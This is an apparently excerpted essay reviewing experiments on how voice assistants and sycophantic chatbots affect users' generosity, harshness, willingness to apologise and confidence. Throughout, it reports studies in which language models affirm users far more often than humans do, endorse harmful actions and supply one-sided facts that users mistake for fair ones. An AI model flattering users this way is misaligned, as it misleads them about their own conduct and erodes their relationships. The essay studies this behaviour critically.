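Five experiments by Paul, Mohanty and Bond (2021) suggest that voice assistants can make people behave better. Participants ordered food or groceries either from a voice assistant called Erica or on an ordinary website. The research institute MSI summarizes the experiments in *Does Alexa Make Humans More Humane?* (2022).

People were more likely to agree to add a tip when they heard the question from Erica than when they read the same words on a screen. Those who heard Erica were also more willing to round up a grocery bill for charity, to choose more expensive brands that supported a cause and, in the last experiment, to donate part of what they had earned by taking part. The peer-reviewed version, *The role of voice-enabled smart devices in promoting prosocial shopping behavior* (2026), reports four studies with the same general result.

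If ordering from Erica had made people feel powerful, one would expect the opposite result. Tassiello and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt powerful spent more on themselves, while those who felt powerless spent more on others. Paul and colleagues explain their result by social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody. On this view, Erica's voice, name and personality remind people how they are supposed to behave around others. When the researchers reminded website users that Christmas was coming, the gap between the two groups narrowed, which fits this explanation.

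The experiments don't rule out that users feel powerful, though, because Erica asked customers for a tip, and a customer who has to say "no" aloud is hardly giving orders at that moment. The experiments also compared Erica with a website, so they don't show whether people are as generous with an assistant as they would be with a human cashier.

Some of the generosity may come from inattention to prices. Park, Han and Sela found that people who shop by voice are less attentive to prices because spoken figures are harder to keep in mind. In one experiment, 52% of people who used a voice assistant paid extra for faster shipping, compared with 24% of those who typed to a chatbot with the same script and 23% of those who used a website. Customers who barely notice the price may round up a bill or buy the more expensive brand without feeling any more charitable, while those typing to a chatbot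 would see the figures on the screen.

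## How people treat others after talking to a machine

The last link in the hypothesis is carryover, in which dealing with a machine changes how people then treat or judge other people. Without it, a feeling of power over a chatbot would matter little to anyone else. Several experiments have found carryover within minutes. But in most of them the machine either deferred to nobody or deferred to everyone alike, so they are stronger evidence that machines can change how people treat each other than that deference causes the change.

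### Harsher marks for a stranger

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, ran two experiments with 1,261 participants. Each participant spent two and a half minutes thinking up a funny caption for a photograph with a partner, with a chance of winning $25. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a fellow participant called Alex, but every partner was GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Participants then rated a caption, "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor.

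People who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor lower on a ten-point scale than people who had worked with "Alex". In the first experiment the difference was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had worked with "Alex" would give Taylor the higher rating about 57% of the time.

In the second experiment, d was 0.24 for ratings that Taylor would supposedly see and 0.21 for ratings that only the researchers would see. The private result suggests that people thought less of the caption and weren't just being less tactful about it.

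Tey and colleagues used the same model for both groups, so the main difference was whether participants believed their partner was an AI or a person. A real AI and a real person would also have differed in speed, knowledge and style, and the study could not have shown which difference mattered. The two conditions were still not identical, because they adjusted the model's instructions to make "Alex" write more like a person. But a separate sample of 946 people found captions from the two conditions equally funny, so better jokes from the AI probably don't explain why participants marked Taylor down.

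Deference cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was there to help both groups and only one became harsher. At most, people made more use of its willingness to do what they asked when they thought they were dealing with a machine. The transcripts support this. The AI group was more demanding, by about half a standard deviation, and treated its partner more as a tool. It also got the partner to write more of the captions and wrote fewer itself.

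Tey and colleagues think this attitude carried over to how participants judged Taylor. That is plausible, but their main article does not report whether the most demanding participants also judged Taylor most harshly.

The experiments also didn't include people who rated the caption without chatting to anyone first, a gap that weakens much of the research on power too. The results could therefore mean that talking to an AI makes people harsher, or that a few minutes of joking with a fellow participant makes them kinder to the next one. If the second explanation is right, an evening with a chatbot would leave the café owner no harsher towards her staff than an evening alone.

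### Cooperation after playing a bot

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments on what people do when their own money is at stake. The 4,171 participants made over 83,000 decisions in a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

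Participants played ten rounds against a simple computer program, which some believed was another person. They then played ten rounds with another participant.

People who had knowingly played a bot cooperated less with a new person afterward. In the first experiment the odds ratio was 0.48, but those who had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that their human partner was fake. The researchers changed how they paired people for the second experiment, and the two groups were then equally suspicious. The effect on cooperation was smaller but remained, with an odds ratio of 0.74, which means that someone who would otherwise have cooperated half the time would do so about 43% of the time.

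Each of these bots followed one of four fixed strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random, or tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. None of them obeyed, agreed with or praised anyone, but the bot that always cooperated comes closest to a deferential assistant, since it cooperated even when participants defected. Participants took advantage of it, cooperating with it less than with a supposedly human player who used the same strategy.

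In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe a similar imbalance as a general possibility. People may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

However, exploiting the bot does not seem to have taught people to exploit each other. Participants whose first partner had always cooperated were later more cooperative than those whose first partner had chosen at random (odds ratios of 1.86 and 1.60 in the two experiments). The researchers found no sign that this benefit depended on whether the partner was a bot or a supposed human, although it faded after a few rounds in the second experiment. The benefit was somewhat larger for participants whose first partner had played tit for tat (3.11 and 1.93). This hints that a partner who retaliates prepares people better for dealing with others than one who never does, but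 the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Harrell and Traeger also report that people had less empathic concern for bots and took their perspective less. The questions were about the bot, such as how hard participants were trying to see the world through "Robot M's" eyes, and participants answered them before playing any rounds. Someone can reasonably make little effort to see through the eyes of a simple program without having become worse at understanding people, so this result does not show the loss of perspective-taking that psychologists have attributed to power.

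People who felt less empathy for their first partner cooperated less with the next one. Adjusting for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy accounts for roughly a third of the bot's effect. The rest could have other causes. For instance, Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may find a human partner confusing and unpredictable after playing with a machine.

### Unfair machines and humanlike ones

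Two other research groups have found carryover that seems to work in quite different ways. In experiments by Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024), reported in *AI-induced indifference*, either an AI or a person treated participants unfairly, for example by giving them too little money. Participants could then, at a cost to themselves, punish someone who had been unfair to others. In the largest experiment, with 1,004 people, 64% of those treated unfairly by the AI chose to punish, compared with 77% of those treated unfairly by a person.

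Zhang and colleagues support the explanation that people blame an AI less than a person for the same unfair decision, which weakens their desire to see injustice punished. This could matter to someone when a computer rejects their loan application. But it has little to do with deference, because the AI had power over the participants.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that seeing a machine as more human leads people to see other people as less human. In one of their five main studies, 280 people read an article that described AI as either very good or rather poor at understanding emotions. They then rated AI and an ordinary stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human). Those who read that AI was very good at understanding emotions rated AI higher (41 versus 27) and the stranger lower (78 versus 83) than those who read that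 it was rather poor.

They also seemed to care less about how companies treat their workers. After reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, 65% of them chose an Amazon gift card over one from Costco, compared with 52% of the other group. In another study, 37% of people who had read about an emotionally responsive virtual assistant gave a small bonus to a mental health fund for customer service workers, compared with 50% of those who had read about a less responsive one.

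Kim and McGill call the mechanism assimilation. Once people see AI as similar to humans, their views of the two move closer together, and because they still think AI has less of a mind, they come to think less of humans. The effect reversed when a robot had abilities far beyond any human's, such as X-ray vision, presumably because these reminded people how different it was. Current chatbots sound sympathetic but also know far more than any one person, so it is hard to say whether they would lower or raise people's view of humans.

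Participants in these studies watched or read about the machines but never gave them orders. In the first study, Kim and McGill tested whether a threatening robot had made people want more power, and found that desire for power did not explain the result. That finding does not settle whether a *sense* of power could have such an effect, since people can want power because they feel they have none.

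Tey and colleagues' caption writers became harsher after treating their partner as a tool, while Kim and McGill's participants thought less of people after seeing a machine as almost a person. If both findings are right, making a chatbot warmer could lead its users to treat it better but think less of people.

### Bad habits

In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the clinical psychologist Sherry Turkle warns that people could get used to using crass and dictatorial language with AI, then use it on each other without realizing. This is the most familiar worry about obedient machines, and it doesn't depend on a theory of power or humanness.

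*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops this worry into a hypothesis called norm leakage. Researchers had long argued that people apply the manners they use with each other to computers. Gu and colleagues suggest that habits formed with chatbots can also carry over to people. A chatbot responds to a blunt command as readily as to a polite request, and its user never has to smooth things over afterwards. People therefore drop the courtesies to save effort, and each useful answer reinforces the habit. Gu and colleagues expect such habits to spread more easily between situations that feel alike, and talking to a chatbot feels increasingly like talking to a person.

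They say sycophancy multiplies the effect. A chatbot that agrees and flatters rewards selfish messages as well as short ones, so users may come to expect capable helpers with no opinions of their own. Disagreement from a human then feels strange or frustrating. After a year of this, the café owner might resent her bookkeeper for asking what an expense is for.

The existing evidence supports the hypothesis less directly than Gu and colleagues' summary implies. Tey and colleagues' participants were demanding towards the AI itself, and afterwards they judged a caption. Gu and colleagues describe them as adopting a more demanding style after working with the AI, but the analysis of style covered only the first conversation, so it cannot show that the style carried over to conversation with a person. Even towards the AI, participants were no less polite than people who thought they were talking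 to Alex.

Two and a half minutes is also very little time to form a habit. The conversation could have triggered an existing habit, since Tey and colleagues included only people who had used conversational AI more than once or twice. But then one would expect a larger effect among more experienced users, and the researchers found no such difference. Burton and Gaskin's survey is further evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, since people who were curt with voice assistants were no ruder to other people.

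Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, came closer to testing whether the tone people use with an AI carries over to other people. They recruited people who supervise others at work and asked them to praise ChatGPT's answers, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral. Participants then replied to an email from a fictional subordinate who had forgotten to test part of a new product. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion in their replies than those who had praised it, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

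That is a fairly large difference, but there were only 151 replies across the four groups. The researchers report a difference between blame and praise but none between blame and a neutral tone, so praising ChatGPT may have made people gentler. Participants had also just spent two tasks writing in a tone the researchers chose for them. Some may have assumed they should keep using it, even though the email instructions asked for an authentic reply.

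Gu and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the evidence. Most of it comes from short experiments, so they do not know whether the effects last or build up with use. They also do not know how large the effects are in real life, where messaging apps already encourage people to be brief. They consider several questions largely untested, including whether highly compliant or deferential systems make the problem worse. They accept that some people may practice patience with AI, or may be curt only with machines, especially if they would otherwise be curt with someone they love.

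### Three weeks of agreement

One experiment has since tested agreement, which is one part of deference, over three weeks of use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The chatbots had the same instructions about tone and style and differed only in how they responded to the user's views, so the experiment isolates the effect of agreement better than most research on AI.

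People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with others. The sycophantic chatbot also came much closer than the neutral one to making people feel as understood as the humans in their lives did, and this seemed to explain part of their lower satisfaction.

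This suggests another kind of carryover, in which friends and family seem worse by comparison even though they have not changed. If the café owner never has to explain anything to the chatbot twice, a friend who needs a second explanation may start to seem slow to her. She could feel this without having become curt or feeling powerful.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested perspective-taking directly, in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of a sycophantic chatbot took the other person's perspective no less than users of a neutral one, and blamed that person no more. This tests the power account better than any of the experiments with bots, because it varied an AI's agreement and then measured perspective-taking towards a human. The result counts against that account, though one conversation may be too short to have an effect, and the experiment did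 not vary obedience. Other researchers have found that sycophantic advice makes people less willing to apologize, which could happen even if they understand the other person's view.

### Habit or power?

Both the habit account and the power account imply that a deferential assistant could make the café owner treat her supplier worse. Habits need only practice and reward, so she could pick up a curt style even from a chatbot that makes her feel ignorant. On the power account, the effect occurs only if she feels powerful.

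The habit and power accounts also predict different changes over time. A habit should grow stronger with each order a user gives. A feeling of power may fade as obedience becomes routine, since Fast and colleagues found that power at work was linked to overconfidence only when people had it in mind. Users becoming gradually ruder over a year would fit the habit account better, while a change in the first few days that later wore off would fit the power account better.

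If talking to a chatbot makes people ruder to others through habit, a user who always writes "please" and thanks the chatbot should be protected, because she has no rude habit to carry over. But the chatbot still does whatever she asks, so her courtesy might not stop her from feeling powerful.

The power account also predicts a wider range of effects. A habit of giving orders might change how she writes to the supplier, but there is no obvious reason it would make her too sure that the second café will succeed. If power is responsible, she should become overconfident even about judgments she makes alone.

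None of the carryover experiments measured whether participants felt powerful, so their results cannot be used to choose between the two accounts. Participants in Tey and colleagues' study may have been demanding out of habit or because they felt in charge. Tey and colleagues suggest that a "cool down" period between using an AI and evaluating a person might help. If a few minutes removed the effect, a lasting habit would be an unlikely explanation, but a brief feeling of power would still be possible.

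## Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

People often ask chatbots about quarrels with partners, relatives and friends. In one survey, nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from an AI. The chatbot has only the user's account, and if it agrees with all of it, the user may become surer of being right and less willing to apologize. Power would probably have a similar effect on someone who has stopped considering other people's perspectives, so advice about conflicts is a good place to look for effects like those of power.

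Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured how often chatbots side with their users, then ran three experiments on how this affects people.

### How often chatbots side with users

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models three kinds of prompt. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all of these. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

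On the general requests, humans affirmed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, while the models did so in about 87%, more than twice as often. According to The Decoder, the models scored between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human rate, with an average gap of 48 points. The article says that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans, but this figure is also a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase from 39% to about 58%. It is slightly higher than 48 and covers both the advice requests and the Reddit posts, according to Stanford University (2026).

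These rates leave out answers that took no clear position:

affirmation rate = affirming answers / (affirming answers + disapproving answers)

The 87% affirmation rate covers only answers that gave an explicit verdict. For the typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 answers to general requests, so the rate does not mean that chatbots praise 87% of what people tell them. The researchers also tried counting the unclear answers in other ways, and the models still affirmed users far more than humans did.

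The models sided with the Reddit posters 51% of the time. One poster had found no trash bins in a park and left bags of garbage hanging on a tree. Readers replied that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o said the poster was not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

On its own, the 51% could reflect either a tendency to flatter or a poor grasp of what Reddit readers find objectionable, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and random choices would also have cleared about half of the posters. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often the same models blame people whom readers had cleared. The results for general requests suggest that flattery is at least part of the explanation, because random verdicts would not be favorable 87% of the time.

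The models also affirmed 47% of the harmful actions on which they took a position. These prompts were single sentences without context, and some were fairly mild. For example, one person had realized that they didn't have to do anything, so they wouldn't, and GPT-5 called this "a powerful realization".

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint, which has the same title, that they tested the models between March and August of that year. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers have since released much newer models, so these rates show how common the behavior was in 2025, not how often a current assistant sides with its user.

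### Feeling right and making amends

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes. The researchers had adapted these from Reddit posts. Readers had blamed the person who wrote each post, but GPT-4o had cleared that person. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong.

In the third experiment, 800 people each exchanged eight rounds of messages with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past, such as a time when they had excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. They checked that the agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as ordinary commercial chatbots did.

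Participants in all three experiments then rated, on seven-point scales, how right their behavior had been and how willing they were to apologize, to do something to make things better, and to change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being right | Willingness to make amends |
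|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with the supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The points are easier to interpret than the percentages. In the live chat, people rated their own rightness at about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale, after talking to the critical chatbot and about 5.2 after talking to the agreeable one. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot were also less willing to make amends, averaging about 4.4 compared with 4.9, but even after eight rounds of agreement they were still, on average, slightly more inclined to make amends than not.

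The effects were probably larger in the imagined disputes because participants knew only a short description and the reply. Someone who reads that her behavior was fine, and is then asked how right she was, may largely repeat what she has read. A person who lived through a conflict also has her own memories of it. The live chat is therefore a better guide to what happens outside the laboratory, although the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, where people could easily change their minds.

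The live chat has a different weakness because nobody outside the real conflicts had judged them. Readers had blamed the people in the imagined disputes, so participants who felt more right about those were mistaken, at least by the readers' standard. In the real conflicts, some participants who came away feeling more justified may have been correct, and some who had talked to the critical chatbot may have felt guilty for no good reason. The experiment shows that a chatbot's opinion can change how people judge their own behavior, but not that agreement left them further from the truth.

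### The letters

Cheng and colleagues also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of the participants who had received a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply.

This is the most concrete result in the article, but it is less impressive because people almost certainly weren't writing to real friends and relatives. The article does not say which experiment the letters came from, but it describes participants writing to the other person only in the experiments on imagined disputes. After the live chat, they wrote about their impressions of the chatbot instead. The letters therefore show how people think someone in that situation should write. We don't know whether anyone apologized less in real life, because the live chat experiment measured only what people said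 they were willing to do.

These results also concern only the dispute that the participant had just read about or discussed. If the café owner's chatbot assures her that she was right to snap at her supplier, she may be less willing to apologize. The power account predicts a wider change, such as less consideration that afternoon for a waitress the chatbot never mentioned. None of the three experiments tested for such an effect.

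### The other person's point of view

To understand why agreement might discourage people from making amends, Cheng and colleagues searched the live conversations for mentions of the other person and remarks about why that person might see the situation differently. The sycophantic chatbot made both less often than the critical one. It raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, according to the preprint's appendix.

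This resembles the loss of perspective-taking that psychologists have attributed to power, but the finding is about what the chatbot wrote. The researchers did not test how well users understood the other person. A user may be able to see why her sister is upset but not think about it during a conversation in which it never comes up. If so, one question from a friend might be enough to remind her.

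The researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test, and the chatbots' instructions explain some of the difference. A chatbot instructed to treat someone's behavior as unjustified has to give reasons, most obviously that the behavior hurt somebody, while one instructed to approve of the behavior doesn't need to mention the person it affected.

But the instructions to criticize are probably not the whole explanation. In their work on sycophancy and human relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues compared advice from sycophantic, neutral and critical chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot's advice focused more on the user and less on other people than the advice from either of the others. But the researchers found no loss in users' own perspective-taking when they tested it, so a chatbot can apparently leave out the other side of a story without making its user worse at seeing it.

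### Tone, source and warnings

The two experiments on imagined disputes also tested whether a reply's tone or apparent author mattered. In one, half of the replies were warm, informal and humanlike, and the other half neutral and machinelike. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions."

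In the other experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the replies were the same. Participants thought the replies were better and more trustworthy when told a person had written them, and they were keener to consult that adviser again. But sycophancy changed their judgments about the dispute by a similar amount in both cases. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two sources, but a large one is unlikely.

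This suggests that agreement from a machine has no special effect. A friend who always took the café owner's side might affect her just as much. Chatbots differ in how often they agree, because they are available at any hour and, at least in 2025, took the user's side far more readily than people did.

Telling people that a reply comes from an AI therefore doesn't seem to protect them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested stronger warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict, using the same eight-round format. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

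The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot (moral trust fell by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations) and made them less inclined to use it again. The warnings had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, but the result on feeling right is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Before the study, the researchers had decided that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. The warnings reduced the feeling of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals extended to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small but useful benefit is still possible.

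The warnings also didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings, which would explain why knowing about it helps so little. Chief executives surely know that subordinates flatter their bosses, and knowing this may help them just as little.

### Trusting an adviser or feeling powerful?

Nobody in these experiments reported how powerful they felt, so the results could have a simpler explanation. People asked for an opinion about a conflict and may have partly believed the one they received.

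In the experiment that varied the supposed source of the advice, sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. We would expect this if they trusted the adviser as a judge, but not if they felt superior to it as a servant, because a servant has to approve and his approval is therefore very weak evidence. Participants in the live chat also seem to have mistaken agreement for impartiality. When they described the chatbot in their own words, 7% of those with the sycophantic version called it objective or unbiased, nearly the same as the 8% of those with the critical version.

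The results also differ from research on power and advice, in which people who felt powerful gave less weight to other people's opinions. Participants in the sycophancy experiments shifted their judgments toward the verdict they received. This is only weak evidence against the power account, because powerful people may readily accept advice that supports them. A better test would be to have a sycophantic chatbot take the user's side in one conflict, then see whether she ignores a human adviser who criticizes her in another.

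### Agreement compared with criticism

Like many studies of power, Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral condition, and this is their most important limit. Every participant received either approval or disapproval.

Suppose the café owner would rate how right she was at 5.2 after talking to the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. If she would have given a 4.2 after a neutral conversation, agreement accounts for the whole difference. If she would have given a 5.2, agreement had no effect, and the critical chatbot persuaded her to reconsider.

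Cheng and colleagues left out the neutral condition because, when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Someone who admits to not inviting a friend to a party and hears no objection may well conclude that they did nothing wrong. This suggests that obedience and agreement may be harder to separate in practice than in theory. If the café owner asks for a harsh letter and the chatbot writes it without comment, she may take its silence as a sign that the letter is fair.

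Ibrahim and colleagues later created a more convincingly neutral chatbot by having GPT-4o answer without instructions to take a side, then running the answer through the model again to remove any validating language. Their challenging chatbot pointed out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

In their three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views after each conversation than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Without the neutral group for comparison, the researchers could easily have concluded that agreement makes people more certain, when much of the difference may have come from the challenging chatbot making people less certain.

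This makes it likely that some of the one-point difference in the live chat came from criticism. It doesn't overturn the live chat's result, because feeling certain during conversations about work, habits and relationships isn't the same as feeling right about a particular quarrel. The difference in willingness to apologize was smaller, at half a point, and the sycophantic chatbot's effect would be smaller still if the critical chatbot caused part of that difference.

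### Needing friends less

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly studied whether sycophantic chatbots affect how people see their close relationships. In the first of their five studies, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much they would want different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted much more emotional support and recognition of their strengths from people than from AI, but about the same amount of practical advice from each.

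In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on recognizing people's strengths (d = 0.73), which people had said they wanted from friends and family. It did not score higher on practical advice, which they had said they wanted from an AI.

In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two chatbots, then predicted how a conversation about the same problem would go with a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

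The paper's title, which says that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful over time, combines two results, both of them small effects. The finding about effort comes from a single conversation, and participants were predicting how effortful a talk with a friend would be. Only the lower satisfaction with real social interactions comes from the three-week study.

After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral chatbot (d = 0.19). They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But its agreement did not lead them to rate themselves more favorably against the average person (d = 0.06) or make them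 less open to the possibility that they were wrong.

This suggests one way an agreeable chatbot could affect people as power does, without making them feel powerful over a machine. According to the social distance theory, if the café owner talks to a chatbot after a bad day instead of calling her sister, she needs her sister less and may make less effort to understand her. So far there is evidence only for the first step. Participants became more inclined to turn to the chatbot, but they spent as much time with other people as before.

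### What people choose

Users tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers higher than the critical one's, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people chatted briefly with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best than that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging one tended to call it the most objective.

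The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. The 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default settings.

People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart take the longer, more detailed messages as a sign that these participants were thinking harder about the problem. That is plausible, but people also write more when challenged just because they have to defend themselves.

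The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and how deeply people engaged with the problem. This fits the finding that ordinary chatbots already tend to take the user's side. If the default chatbot is the baseline, then asking for validation made little difference, and being challenged changed people's behavior.

Someone who already uses an ordinary chatbot therefore has to choose between the agreement she is used to and something more critical. Changing a chatbot's behavior may be easier than getting people to like the change. Lee also reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to merely agree cut the number of replies that went along with users' delusions by 73.8%. The café owner could give her chatbot a similar instruction today, but if she is like most participants in these studies, she will enjoy the conversations less.

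## Sycophantic chatbots and users' confidence

A chatbot that takes users' side in a quarrel can make them more confident that they were right, but quarrels seldom have a correct answer to check that confidence against. To show that people are overconfident, researchers have to compare their confidence with their accuracy, as the overconfidence score in the power experiments does. Studies of agreeable chatbots have covered political opinions, self-ratings, guesses and financial decisions. They reach different conclusions about the harm, partly because only some of them measured accuracy.

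### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers divided them into four groups:

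- One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views.
- Another discussed it with a chatbot instructed to question their views and suggest other perspectives.
- A third discussed it with a chatbot that had no special instructions.
- The control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

Participants rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. In the second experiment, which had a similar design, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5.

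The conversation about pets provides the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels lacked. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Agreement therefore had an effect of its own, beyond any contrast with criticism.

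These changes are small. Someone who was 70% certain beforehand would end up about 74% certain. The changes also don't show that anyone became overconfident, because gun control has no agreed right answer. A person who has heard three good new arguments for her opinion may be justified in holding it more firmly.

Rathje and colleagues expected the chatbot without special instructions to make users' attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. At least on gun control, attitudes became more extreme only when the researchers told the chatbot to agree with users.

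### Feeling better than average

The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves higher, compared with the average person, on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is closer to overconfidence. Nobody tested the participants' intelligence, but random assignment should have made the groups about equally intelligent, and a brief chat about politics is a poor reason for one group to rate itself higher. People also already tend to rate themselves above average on such traits, so a further rise probably makes their ratings less accurate.

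This result fills a gap in the research on chief executives, in which nobody had varied the flattery. Rathje and colleagues varied it among participants who held no office. Flattery can apparently raise people's opinion of themselves even when they have no real power.

It is less clear that the rise in users' self-ratings lasts. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such rise after three weeks of use, but their sycophantic chatbot had the same tone as the neutral one. Self-ratings may rise only when a chatbot openly praises users rather than just agreeing with them, or the rise may fade within days.

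### One-sided facts and validation

A sycophantic chatbot usually both validates a user's opinion and gives facts that support it. If the café owner says she supports stricter gun control, it may call this a thoughtful position and list statistics in favor of stricter laws. Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts in their third experiment, in which 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, and others only validated the user's view or disagreed with it.

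People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. The researchers conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This finding counts against the idea that agreement makes people surer by making them feel powerful. If that were the reason, warm approval should have made them surer even without statistics. But a single experiment can miss a small effect, and this one covered only political opinions. Validation could still explain why people rate themselves more highly.

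Participants generally saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both gave one-sided information. People who mistake a slanted selection of facts for a fair one can become overconfident even if they reason perfectly.

### How selected examples mislead a perfect reasoner

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) examine what happens when a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess and the user takes them for a fair sample. They assume that the user follows Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. In its simplest form, the rule says:

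new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the guess is right / chance of seeing it if the alternative is right)

Suppose the café owner suspects that her supplier delivers every order late. The alternative is that he is late half the time, and she considers the two equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. She gives a chatbot several years of delivery records and tells it what she suspects. It replies with an example of a late delivery.

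If the supplier is always late, a delivery picked at random is certain to be late. If he is late half the time, the chance is one in two. A late example therefore looks twice as likely under her guess, and the odds rise to 2 to 1. A second late delivery raises them to 4 to 1, and a third to 8 to 1. She now gives her guess a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

But the chatbot looked for deliveries that matched her suspicion instead of picking them at random. It would have found three late ones even if the supplier were on time half the time, so she becomes 89% confident whether or not her guess is right.

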